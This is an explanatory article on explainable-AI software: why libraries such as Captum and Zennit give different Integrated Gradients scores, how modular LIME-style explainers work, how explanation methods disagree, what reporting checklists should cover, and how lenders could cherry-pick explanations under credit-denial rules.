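The choice of library can also be a setting. Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, can run Integrated Gradients through either Captum or Zennit. According to its *Tutorial Explore Explanation Wrappers*, users who have both installed need to name Zennit explicitly if they want it. The same script may therefore run different code on two computers, depending on which libraries are installed.

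### An ECG classifier explained twice

In *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification*, Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of library matters when the settings match. They trained a convolutional network on electrocardiograms (ECGs), 12-channel recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to tell healthy recordings from ones with right bundle branch block. This conduction fault produces an M-shaped pattern in channel V1. The network classified 97% of the test cases correctly.

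They then explained its predictions with Integrated Gradients in two packages for time series. TSInterpret runs the method through Captum, and SIGN-XAI-2 runs it through Zennit. Both used a zero baseline and 50 steps. Over 443 test cases, the mean Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.14, and no case had a correlation above 0.5. The top 5% of points had a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.26, which means that the two lists shared about 41% of their points. (The paper describes a test set of 10% of 3,316 records, which would be about 332 cases, so either the split or the count is wrong.)

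Four other methods gave identical explanations in different packages once the parameters matched. These were the plain gradient, occlusion, feature ablation (which removes features one at a time) and deconvolution, a variant of the gradient for convolutional networks. Peter and colleagues do not identify why Integrated Gradients differed.

In the paper's example, only the Zennit version highlighted the M-shaped pattern. That version may still be wrong, because the network may have learned to use another sign of the condition, or a quirk of the recordings, which a correct explanation would highlight instead. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also favours tall peaks, because it multiplies the average gradient by the height of the signal. The M-shaped pattern usually contains some of the tallest peaks in V1, so it could stand out even if the gradients were mostly noise. Gumpfer and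 Hannig, who co-wrote the paper, also helped develop the method behind SIGN-XAI-2, which is another reason to want a test that does not depend on how the heatmap looks.

### Checking code on untrained networks

In *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, Koenen and Wright (2023) tested their R package, innsight, by comparing its scores with those of five Python packages: Captum, Zennit, shap, iNNvestigate and DeepLIFT. They used 1,600 small networks with random weights and gave each network 16 random inputs. Because these networks had learned nothing, their heatmaps could not look right or wrong, so the scores could only be compared numerically. They treated differences of up to 0.000001 as rounding error.

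Most results agreed within this limit, and Koenen and Wright traced the main exceptions to specific lines of code or design decisions:

| Method | Package that differed | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | Takes the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at the end |
| DeepSHAP, SHAP's method for neural networks | shap | Treats max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several values, differently |
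| αβ-rule of layer-wise relevance propagation | iNNvestigate | Splits the constant terms in each layer into positive and negative parts differently |

The third difference appeared only in networks with constant terms, so a test on networks without them would have missed it. The comparison is limited because the networks were shallow and because Koenen and Wright adjusted some packages to make the settings match, which an ordinary user might not know to do.

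Scores used to evaluate explanations can vary in the same way. Peter and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of explanation toolkits by Le and colleagues found substantial differences between implementations of the same evaluation metrics. Peter and colleagues found no such difference themselves, but they could compare only one metric, a standard measure also widely used outside explainability. Someone who chooses an explainer by its faithfulness score may therefore need to check which toolkit computed the score.

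### What may have gone wrong with the ECGs

Captum and Zennit probably don't compute fundamentally different versions of Integrated Gradients, since Koenen and Wright found that innsight's results matched those of both Captum 0.6.0 and Zennit 0.5.0. The rule for approximating the integral is also unlikely to cause a negative correlation, because at 50 steps it usually changes the scores only modestly. The explanations below are conjectures based on the packages' documentation.

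TSInterpret may have altered the scores after Captum computed them. FZI's *TSR*, the reference page from the research centre that maintains TSInterpret, shows two processing steps that are on by default. One normalises the scores. The other, temporal saliency rescaling, replaces each score with the product of a time-point score and a channel score. TSInterpret's example of Integrated Gradients keeps the rescaling on. Peter and colleagues mention matching the baseline and the number of steps, but not the rescaling option.

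The reported numbers are roughly what one would expect if one package had discarded the signs. If scores are spread evenly around zero, their correlation with their absolute values is 0, and the observed correlation was −0.14. Half of the top 5% of absolute values would then be large positive scores and half large negative ones, so the overlap with the top 5% of signed scores would be one third. The observed overlap was 0.26. The main evidence against this explanation is that the other four methods matched exactly, which would be surprising if TSInterpret had rescaled those too. However, FZI's page does not list deconvolution among the methods available through this part of TSInterpret, so at least that comparison probably used other software.

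Zennit could also have caused the difference. Unless the user names a class to explain, it multiplies each gradient by the model's output at that point. For a network with one output, this amounts to explaining $\tfrac12 f^2$ instead of $f$. Take

$$f = 1.2\,\min(2x_1, 1) + \max(0,\ 2x_2 - 1)$$

at $(1, 1)$ with a baseline of zeros. Feature $x_1$ acts in the first half of the path and $x_2$ in the second. Integrated Gradients gives them 1.2 and 1, but Zennit's default weighting gives 0.72 and 1.7, because the output is larger by the time $x_2$ acts.

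This would fit the exact match on the plain gradient, where the weighting multiplies every score by the same number and so disappears after normalisation. It could therefore affect Integrated Gradients alone, if the ECG network has a single output. But the example code on SIGN-XAI-2's download page, *Extended variant of ZeNNit with SIGNed explanations*, names a class, which avoids the problem. Peter and colleagues may also have named one.

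The completeness check would help test both ideas, because rescaled or output-weighted scores generally fail it. Users can also try a function with a known answer, such as the rectangle at $(4, 3)$, where both scores should be 6.

### The case for packages

These problems do not mean that users should write their own explainers. Koenen and Wright found the discrepancies because several public packages implement the same methods and anyone can compare them. Nobody can compare a private script in this way, and it may contain errors as easy to miss as the absent normalisation rule that Nishankar and colleagues describe.

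Packages also save work. Every package in Koenen and Wright's speed test produced its explanations within seconds, even for deep networks and several large images. This makes it practical to explain whole datasets. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* reports that Zennit and two companion tools helped researchers analyse millions of ImageNet images and find cases where a model relied on irrelevant artefacts. Such a study would have taken much more work if the researchers had needed to write and test propagation rules for each new network.

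Automatic choices can prevent mistakes by users without a background in explainability. Someone who has never heard of TreeSHAP can still get a fast algorithm for a tree-based model, because shap's "auto" option selects a method based on the model. Shared defaults also make studies easier to compare. If two hospitals both use Captum with a zero baseline and 50 steps, a difference between their explanations is less likely to come from the explainer than if each had chosen its own settings.

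This last argument depends on the hospitals running the same code, because the ECG comparison shows that the name of the method, the baseline and the number of steps are not always enough to reproduce an explanation. The shared default must also show users something useful. A zero baseline compares an ECG with a flat line, but a cardiologist may want to know how the ECG differs from a healthy recording.

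Users don't have to accept a package's defaults to benefit from its tested code. Captum lets the user pass a different baseline in the same call, so the cardiologist could supply a typical healthy ECG, aligned with the patient's heartbeat, and still use the library's integration code. It is harder when the package has no argument for the choice the user wants to change.

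## Explainers built from interchangeable modules

A package's user can change only the settings its developers expose. A modular explainer has separate parts that the user can replace, such as the rule for drawing perturbations. Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) argue for this design in *bLIMEy* (short for "build LIME yourself"). They argue that people mistake LIME for the whole idea of surrogate explanations, when it is one of a large family. Changing LIME often meant editing its source code, although users could already switch off its bins or change its kernel width.

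In later research consistent with this view, Knab and colleagues sort the many variants of LIME by which of its steps they change: generating features, drawing samples, fitting the surrogate or presenting the result.

Sokol and colleagues also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which they take to mean that no single method can beat all others on every problem. This is a reason to offer several explainers, but it doesn't show that a particular user will pick a better one than the default. To do that, the user needs knowledge of the problem or a score they can trust.

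### Three modules and their options

The first module, the interpretable representation, turns the input into features a person can understand. The second samples perturbations and queries the model on them. The third fits a surrogate and extracts an explanation from it.

| Module | Options | LIME's choice for tables |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable representation | Words, image segments, bins, regions found by a decision tree, or the original columns | Bins with equal numbers of training rows |
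| Data sampling | Switching features on and off, normally distributed noise, MixUp, Growing Spheres | A random bin, then a random value inside it |
| Explanation generation | Linear model or decision tree, with or without distance weights and feature selection | Weighted linear model |

MixUp makes each new point by taking a weighted average of existing ones. Growing Spheres searches outwards from the input until the model's prediction changes.

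Some options rule out others, depending on the type of data. With images and text, the user has to sample by switching segments or words on and off, because random pixels or characters would be meaningless. With tables, the user can sample either the bins or the original values. Dropping features to shorten an explanation works well for tables but leaves gaps in images and sentences.

A linear surrogate needs features on a common scale. Suppose its coefficients are 0.5 per year of age and 0.001 per dollar of income. A difference of 40,000 dollars then changes the output by 40, while a difference of 20 years changes it by only 10, even though age has the much larger coefficient. A decision tree avoids this problem, and it doesn't need a separate binning step because it finds its own bins.

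Replacing one module can also remove something that another depends on. Tabular LIME is local partly because it compares the input's bin with everything outside it. If the user switches the bins off, only the sampler and the distance weights keep the explanation local, and LIME's sampler takes its spread from the whole dataset. Sokol and colleagues criticise an earlier attempt to improve this sampler because its developers tested it with the bins off. The results therefore do not show whether the new sampler would help LIME as people normally use it.

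### Why tabular LIME has to invent values

When LIME hides a segment of an image, a fixed fill colour determines exactly what the altered image looks like. For a table row, the surrogate's zeros and ones record only whether each value is in the input's bin, which does not specify the exact values. The software therefore draws the numbers it gives the model from normal distributions fitted to the training rows in each chosen bin.

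Sokol and colleagues identify the drawn value as one source of the instability, which earlier researchers had noticed but not traced to its source. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, add the choice of bin as a second source. Both papers recommend reversing the order by drawing the numbers first and binning them afterwards. The software then has the numeric and binned versions of every perturbation and never needs to turn a bin back into a number.

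In the earlier example, the feature ranges evenly from −10 to 10, the model's output equals the feature, and the input is 1. With four equal bins and 1,000 perturbations spread evenly over them, LIME's score averages 3.33 with a standard error of 0.25. If the software always used the middle of a bin instead of drawing a value, the error would fall only to 0.23, because most of the randomness comes from which of the other three bins each perturbation lands in.

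Reversing the order does not by itself remove this randomness, because drawing a bin and then a value inside it is equivalent to drawing the value from one combined distribution. A user who draws from that distribution and bins afterwards still gets a standard error of 0.25. The noise arises because the surrogate is fitted only to zeros and ones, which discard all differences between values in the same group. A linear surrogate fitted to the original numbers would return a slope of 1 in every run.

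Sampling before binning also stops the bins from affecting where the samples fall. Suppose the user merges the two lowest bins, which do not contain the input. If the software picks each remaining bin equally often, the score drops from 3.33 to 1.25. If it samples evenly over the whole range and bins afterwards, the score stays at 3.33. Sokol and Flach derive how the score depends on the number of samples per bin for least-squares surrogates in general.

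The user can also choose how local the sample is. Drawing values evenly within 5 of the input reduces the standard error to 0.16, but changes the quantity being estimated from 3.33 to 3.

This choice also burdens the user, who must now find a suitable local sampler. The surrogate can learn only from a sample that includes cases the model treats differently. MixUp can fail to provide one, although Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach (2019), in *FAT Forensics*, write that it guarantees a local sample with opposite classes. If the prediction changes at 5, and MixUp averages an input of 0 with a row at 6, the result crosses the boundary only when the second row has more than five sixths of the weight. The draws also remain random, so Sokol and colleagues still recommend fixing the seed.

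### Samplers and surrogates compared by eye

The experiments in *bLIMEy* are illustrations more than tests. To compare samplers, Sokol and colleagues trained a random forest on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. They picked one flower, generated 150 points around it with each sampler and plotted them by sepal length and width. Some samplers had trouble reaching the nearest decision boundary, and the classes in the samples were clearly unbalanced. The comparison covers one flower and one model and does not measure whether any sampler led to better explanations.

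They compared surrogates on the two moons dataset, 1,000 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, one red and one blue. They again explained a single point, which they describe as carefully selected. The linear surrogate gave scores of −1.10 and 0.69 and misclassified part of the red crescent. The decision tree followed the boundary more closely. Its rules classify a point as blue if its first feature is at most 0.265 or its second is above 0.609.

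They conclude that trees are better for complex boundaries. But the *FAT Forensics* paper, which shows a similar pair of plots, notes that an almost vertical straight line would have approximated the local boundary easily. The distribution of the data tilted the fitted line, and different weights could have corrected the tilt. Some of the linear surrogate's failure may therefore come from the sampling and weighting. The linear surrogate was also LIME without bins, the same departure from normal use that Sokol and colleagues criticise in the earlier work on samplers.

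Other boundaries favour the linear model. Suppose a model predicts "yes" whenever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1. A straight line reproduces this boundary exactly. A tree that splits once, at $x_1 = 0.5$, classifies 75% of points correctly. Splitting each half again, at $x_2 = 0.75$ on the left and 0.25 on the right, raises this to 87.5%. The tree needs many more splits to come close, which makes its rules harder to read.

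The evidence on image representations also comes from a single case, a photograph that Inception v3 classified as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. Sokol and Flach hid every segment except one. The probability was still 77% when they painted each hidden segment in its own average colour, as LIME does, but it fell to 9% when they painted the segments black. The average colours probably preserved the dog's outlines, so "removing" segments this way removed little information. A user who can change the fill colour without changing the sampler or the surrogate can find this fault.

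### FAT Forensics, Zennit and Captum

FAT Forensics is a Python package of interchangeable modules covering fairness, accountability and transparency. One documented explainer for tabular data draws samples with MixUp, labels them with the original model, fits a decision tree to them and takes the explanation from the path to the input's leaf. Other tools in the package reuse the same modules. For example, one function estimates how isolated a case is, on a scale where 1 is the most isolated. Sokol and colleagues used it to check two suggested changes to a census record that would have reversed the prediction. One change produced a very unusual person (0.99) and the other a common one (0.01).

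Sokol and colleagues criticise packages that mainly wrap other people's code. Microsoft's Interpret and Oracle's Skater both included LIME, so both inherited its problems with locality. Sokol's team therefore planned to reimplement the necessary algorithms from scratch. Reimplementing avoids inherited faults but can introduce new ones, as the differences between implementations of Integrated Gradients show.

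Zennit applies the modular idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. A "composite" assigns a propagation rule to each layer according to its type, name or position. The built-in composite EpsilonGammaBox uses the ε-rule for dense layers and the γ-rule for convolutional layers, except the first convolutional layer, which uses a rule that accounts for the allowed range of pixel values. Users can also combine a composite with SmoothGrad, because a composite modifies the gradient and SmoothGrad averages gradients.

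Occlusion doesn't use gradients, so a composite has no effect on its results, according to *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*. A user who combines the two would get ordinary occlusion scores and might think they reflect the composite's rules.

The same paper describes Captum as very customisable but says that it takes a lot of work to set up up-to-date propagation rules. Captum's flexibility lies mostly in the arguments of its ready-made methods. *o-MEGA* (2025) uses this flexibility to explain a model that matches posts with claims. It searches over Captum's methods and their settings, including baselines and the size of occluded regions, and scores the results for fidelity and plausibility. Scoring for plausibility can favour explanations that look right to people over ones that reflect the model.

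Some newer libraries are modular in a different sense. *SWXAI* (2026), for space-weather forecasting, puts many explanation methods behind one interface, so users can switch models without rewriting the rest of their code. It checks that the model and the input are compatible and returns every explanation in the same format. This helps others rerun an analysis, but two explanations in the same format may still describe different aspects of the model's behaviour.

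### Customising by the developer and by the recipient

The design choices described so far give control to the person who builds the explainer, but the patient or loan applicant who receives the explanation may also want some. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) distinguishes static explainers, which follow a protocol fixed by the designer, from interactive ones. A static explainer might always list the strongest factors, even when the applicant wants to ask about a feature that is not on the list.

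*LIMEtree* (2020), also by Sokol and Flach, attempts to give the recipient this control. LIME explains one class at a time, and its explanations of different classes can appear to contradict each other. LIMEtree instead fits a single regression tree to the probabilities of several classes. A user could use the same tree to find out why the model predicted "husky" rather than "wolf" and whether hiding the snow would change the prediction.

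These questions change which part of the surrogate the recipient reads, but the surrogate and its target quantity stay the same. Redrawing the image segments is a bigger change because it alters the features and requires new perturbations. Sokol and Flach report that user-chosen segments usually work better than automatic ones, but a method that needs a person for every image is hard to use at scale.

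It makes sense to divide control according to what each person can judge. A developer, unlike a patient, can test a sampler on a function with a known answer before anyone sees an explanation. The patient knows whether they want to be compared with healthy people or with others who have the same illness.

### What the extra control costs

The strongest practical argument for modules is that they make faults easier to trace. In the example of the feature between −10 and 10, a user may wonder why LIME gives 3.33 when the model's slope is 1. Replacing one part at a time gives the answer:

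| Representation | Samples from the whole range | Samples within 5 of the input |
|---|---|---|
| Four bins | 3.33 | 3 |
| Original column | 1 | 1 |

The bins cause most of the difference. But the table also shows that testing parts separately can mislead. The sampler makes no difference on the original column, so a user who tested it only there would wrongly conclude that it is harmless with bins too. *What and How of Machine Learning Transparency* (Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial on building such explainers, therefore advises evaluating the parts both on their own and together.

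That soon becomes a lot of work. Three modules with four options each can make 64 explainers, and a fourth module would raise this to 256. Builders also need a reason for each choice. According to the tutorial, they should understand what every part does, match the parts to the needs of the application, tune them, evaluate them, and interpret the explanation in light of the parts' limitations. A hospital with one data scientist may not have time for this, and a carelessly assembled explainer can easily be worse than a default.

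Custom explainers are also harder to compare. In the two moons example, one surrogate returned two scores and the other returned a rule with two thresholds, so rank correlation cannot measure how closely they agree. If two hospitals each build the best explainer for their own patients, they may be unable to tell whether their models differ or only their explanations do.

Building from parts is therefore worthwhile mainly when the user can name something the package gets wrong for their purpose. The cardiologist who wants a comparison with a healthy ECG can do this. Finding the default heatmap unconvincing is not enough, because a different heatmap may look better without being more faithful.

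### Tested defaults with every part exposed

A toolkit can also offer a complete default explainer and let the user replace any part of it. In Zennit, for example, the name EpsilonGammaBox selects a full set of rules, and an experienced user can build a variant with a different rule for one kind of layer. The user still has to supply the lowest and highest possible input values, since these depend on the data. Zennit's developers call the preset best practice, but software tests can only confirm that the code applies the rules correctly, not that the rules are right for a given network.

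*PnPXAI* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) automates more of the choice. It detects the model's architecture, recommends methods that can run on it, tunes their settings and scores the results. Users can add their own methods and measures.

Kim and colleagues tested the tuning on a network that detects liver tumours in CT scans. For most of the 14 recommended methods, the tuned heatmaps placed more of their scores on the liver than the default ones did. LIME and KernelSHAP improved most, which the researchers attribute mainly to the choice of image segments. They counted both healthy liver tissue and tumours as correct, so a heatmap could do well without finding the tumour. The paper cites a study of fairness metrics as the source of the faithfulness score used for tuning, so readers cannot easily check what the tool optimised.

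Automatic recommendations can also be too strict. The published table of valid combinations leaves out Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation for tabular data, although the same paper applies both to a model with 79 medical features. Users can correct this if they can see and edit the table, but in a closed tool they might not learn that the methods were available.

User studies give some support for good defaults. Kim and colleagues surveyed 31 developers and researchers, who rated PnPXAI's automatic recommendations 4.13 out of 5 and its tuning 3.94, a gap too small to mean much in a group this size. Of the 27 who had used explanation tools before, 48% said methods were hard to find and apply, and 70% said explanations were hard to trust. The survey did not compare PnPXAI with any other tool.

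*Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) studied a packaged explainer in DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. Ten novices and ten experts used KernelSHAP and two methods that describe the model as a whole. At least 80% completed every task, and KernelSHAP was the hardest. Novices tended to be satisfied, while experts more often found the explanations incomplete or lacking detail. The overall difference between the groups could be due to chance ($p = 0.082$).

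Participants gave the explanations a median of 5 out of 5 for accuracy, but the study did not check whether these ratings were correct. A novice who is satisfied with a default may be unable to tell that it is wrong. The experts' complaints are a reason to expose more of the explainer, though the study did not test whether the experts would have chosen better parts. In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) proposed a more basic test of how well engineers, consumers and regulators understand the formulas, charts and text summaries used in explanations.

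## Reporting the choices and limiting selective use

Two explanations of the same prediction can conflict because they use different settings or methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured how often methods conflict and asked practitioners what they do about it.

### How practitioners handle conflicting explanations

They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Most considered results to disagree if the top features, their order or their signs differed. All but one thought score sizes could not be compared between methods. The interviewees came from groups and mailing lists devoted to explainability, so other data scientists may see such disagreement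 less often.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One dataset, COMPAS, has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for whether a commercial tool rated them high-risk. They increased the sample sizes until the explanations hardly changed, so estimation error explains little of the disagreement. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly reversed order (a negative rank correlation) for several defendants. On news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words.

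The plain gradient gave similar results to SmoothGrad, and gradient times input gave similar results to Integrated Gradients, but the first pair often disagreed with the second. Much of the disagreement is therefore between sensitivity methods and baseline methods, which measure different things.

On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image segments. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The paper suggests that scoring segments rather than pixels may explain the difference, but the two pairs also used different methods.

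In an online study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also taken part in the interviews, saw five pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network. When they noticed a disagreement, they were asked which explanation they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP most often and gradient times input least often. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Another 23% of the reasons were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

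None of these reasons shows that an explanation reflects the model. Relying on intuition is especially risky when the purpose is to find errors. One participant said that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, which could be a sign of biased data. Someone who rejected that explanation as implausible might miss a real bias.

The paper also reports that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or did not know how to resolve disagreements, but this figure covers only the 14 people who said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

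### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Sarpong and Commey propose checking the following before concluding that two methods really disagree:

1. Do both explain the same model output and use the same features?
2. Do they use the same value function and baseline?
3. How large is each method's estimation error, compared with a run that uses a larger computing budget?
4. If the first two match and estimation error does not explain the gap, report a substantive disagreement.

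Most pairs in Krishna and colleagues' study would fail the second check. The steps also leave out the summary technique. For $\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$, occlusion and the exact Shapley value ranked $x_3$ at opposite ends, even though they used the same output, features and baseline and had no sampling error. Under the four steps, this would count as a substantive disagreement, although both calculations are correct. Users should therefore compare the summary technique too, and the path if there is one. If those also match, the cause may be the software, as in the ECG comparison.

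### The ten-item checklist

To make such checks possible, Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report ten items. They illustrate the checklist with a SHAP explanation of one applicant's credit risk:

| Item | What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| 2 | Features and any processing of the scores | 14 columns |
| 3 | Baseline or background data | 1,000 rows from the training data |
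| 4 | Value function or perturbations | Marginal |
| 5 | Path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP |
| 6 | Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and others |
| 7 | Computing budget, seeds and uncertainty | Exact, no sampling error |
| 8 | Whether scores change when the model is randomised | Yes, cosine similarity below 0.1 |
| 9 | Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| 10 | Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

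Infidelity is the mean squared difference between how much the scores predict the output will change when the input is altered and how much it actually changes.

The example is short enough to fit in a paper's appendix, but it has gaps. Item 7 lists the sampling error as none, which is correct for the feature subsets but leaves out the effect of which 1,000 background rows were chosen. A better entry might read "rows drawn at random with seed 1; income ranked first in 18 of 20 further draws". Item 9 should include measures of both stability and faithfulness, but the example gives only faithfulness.

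The checklist itself omits the software package and its version, even though two packages can return different scores for the same method. It also omits the user's reasons for choosing the settings and any other settings they tried. A user could therefore generate twenty explanations, report only the one that looks best, and still complete the checklist.

### One setting, a range or an average

When several settings are reasonable, the user has to decide how to present the results. The rectangle $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(4, 3)$, with its three baselines of $(0, 0)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, shows the options:

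| Presentation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, baseline $(2, 0)$ | 3 | 9 |
| Range over the three baselines | 3 to 10 | 2 to 9 |
| Average over the three baselines | 6.3 | 5.7 |

Reporting only one setting gives readers a clear answer but does not show them that another baseline would reverse the ranking. This is acceptable if the user has a reason for the comparison and states it.

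A range shows that the ranking depends on the baseline, but not which baseline produces which score. It also hides that the scores always add up to 12, so a reader of the table might think that both features could score 3. The width of the range depends on which settings the user considers reasonable, so leaving out an inconvenient baseline can make the result look more certain.

Averaging the results hides their disagreement. In the LIME example with the cubic function, the slope was −2.4 in one neighbourhood and +2.4 in a wider one. Their average is 0, so a reader who saw only the average could conclude that the feature has no effect in either neighbourhood.

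In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) shows on real data that averaging explanations can hide a gene that some models rank highly. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, using 100 strengths of regularisation, which shrinks a model's coefficients. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points but ranked different genes highest. Bensmail then simulated researchers who average the explanations over a range of strengths and report the top 50 genes. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 of the strongly regularised models in 73 of 100 splits of the data but appeared in none of the 50 simulated reports.

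In a second experiment, Bensmail refitted a published biomarker workflow on 20 resamples of its data. Even the model that best matched the averaged list of 50 genes had only 23 of them in its own top 50. These experiments varied the model, not the explainer, but averaging over explainer settings can likewise produce a ranking that no single setting supports.

A more cautious option is to report only what holds under every setting. Bensmail describes earlier work by Laberge and colleagues that does this for sets of equally accurate models. In the rectangle example, no ranking would hold under every setting, so the user would have to report that the order depends on the baseline.

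If a setting's options correspond to different questions, the user should pick one and say why. If the user has no reason to prefer one option, as with two similar noise levels, reporting the range of results is more honest. Averaging is safest for repeated runs that differ only in their random seed, because they all estimate the same quantity.

### Explanations from an interested party

This advice assumes that the person choosing the settings wants an informative explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider cases where that assumption is doubtful. A developer debugging a model wants to find its faults, but a bank explaining a rejection to a customer who may challenge it has a reason to make the decision look sound.

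Such a bank has many options that don't require it to make a false statement. In a toy example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues used SHAP to explain the same prediction twice. When they changed the background data from the person's own group to the whole population, almost all the credit moved from one feature to the other. The bank could also rerun SHAP with different seeds until it gets a convenient ranking, or change how it represents age in the explainer's input, as in the binning attack.

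The bank can also choose the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest that agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could be quite different even where the predictions agreed. *X Hacking* (2024) describes how someone could automate this choice by searching accurate models for one that keeps a particular feature out of the top of the SHAP ranking. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, 2023) separates strategies that alter the model or its data from those that exploit only the explanation step. A rule about explainer settings would limit only the second kind.

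Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. Even a basic check of whether an explanation matches the model requires running the model on new inputs. An examiner who can do that can test the model directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data the examiner has chosen.

This is convincing for detecting discrimination, but it does less for a rejected applicant, who usually can't run the model and wants to know about one decision. An examiner could answer that question by changing entries in the applicant's record and observing the output, although this is itself a kind of explanation. Bordt and colleagues accept that such tests may resemble explanation methods, but they care that the examiner designs them. Their argument is therefore stronger against letting the bank choose the settings than against explanations in general.

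Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, favour a different remedy, which is to standardise how the provider produces explanations. They study counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the input that would have reversed the decision. In one of their examples, a rejected woman earns €25,000, is 30 and has a temporary job. Either of these changes would have got her the loan:

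| Change | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000 and gender recorded as male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job and age 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A lender that promises in advance to give the explanation with the fewest changes has to reveal the role of gender. If it sees both explanations before stating a rule, it can say that it always reports the one with the smallest distance, give the second explanation, and appear to follow that rule.

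Hinns and colleagues found that auditors could rarely detect such cherry-picking, even with full access to the procedure. On the usual quality measures, its effect was often smaller than the ordinary variation between valid explanations. They also warn that reproducing a reported explanation does not rule out selective disclosure, because the auditor still doesn't know what the provider left out. Their experiments cover only counterfactuals, but the same reasoning applies to a SHAP result with a complete checklist. The lender should therefore have to commit to a procedure before it sees the cases, and keep a record that an auditor can check.

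### The reasons for a credit denial

Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, rejected credit applicants can already obtain the specific reasons for the decision. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered and must include every principal reason. The comment sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help.

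The comment describes two ways for lenders that use credit scores to select the reasons. In both, the lender identifies the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

These groups can lead to different reasons. Suppose the passing mark is 100 and an applicant scores 75:

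| Factor | Applicant | Average just above the mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 20 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 32 | 7 | 33 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 27 | 113 | 38 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first method selects income and time in the current job, while the second selects payment history as the main reason, followed by income. The first method leaves out payment history because, in this example, people who narrowly pass tend to have weak payment histories too, but make up for them with higher incomes. The ban on omitting a principal reason does not resolve this difference, because the reference group determines which reasons count as principal.

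The difference matters if the applicant's payment record contains an error, because the first pair of reasons gives the applicant little cause to check it. A Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 could help. Banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

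Bordt and colleagues expect simple, interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, though they know of no research that tests this. The credit score in the example is simple, since it only adds up points, but the lender can still change the main reason by changing the reference group. For such a model, the shortfalls are the marginal SHAP scores with the sign reversed, and the reference group is the background data.

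The lender has more freedom with more complex models. When features interact, a factor has no separate score to compare with an average, so the lender must first choose an attribution method. The CFPB comment allows any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either approach, but it does not define similarity. In the example, the two approved methods name three different factors in total and share only one, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33. The lender also chooses which applicants count as "slightly above" the passing mark, and a wider band would have different averages.

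If each lender had to use one reference group for all applicants, it could not choose a group case by case, although it could still adopt the one that suits it best overall. An examiner could measure how much the choice of group matters by recalculating the reasons for a sample of rejections with both groups and counting how often the main reason changes.

The notice could also name the comparison, since "income, compared with applicants who narrowly passed" gives the applicant more information than "income" alone. The comment does not require this, or any description of how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
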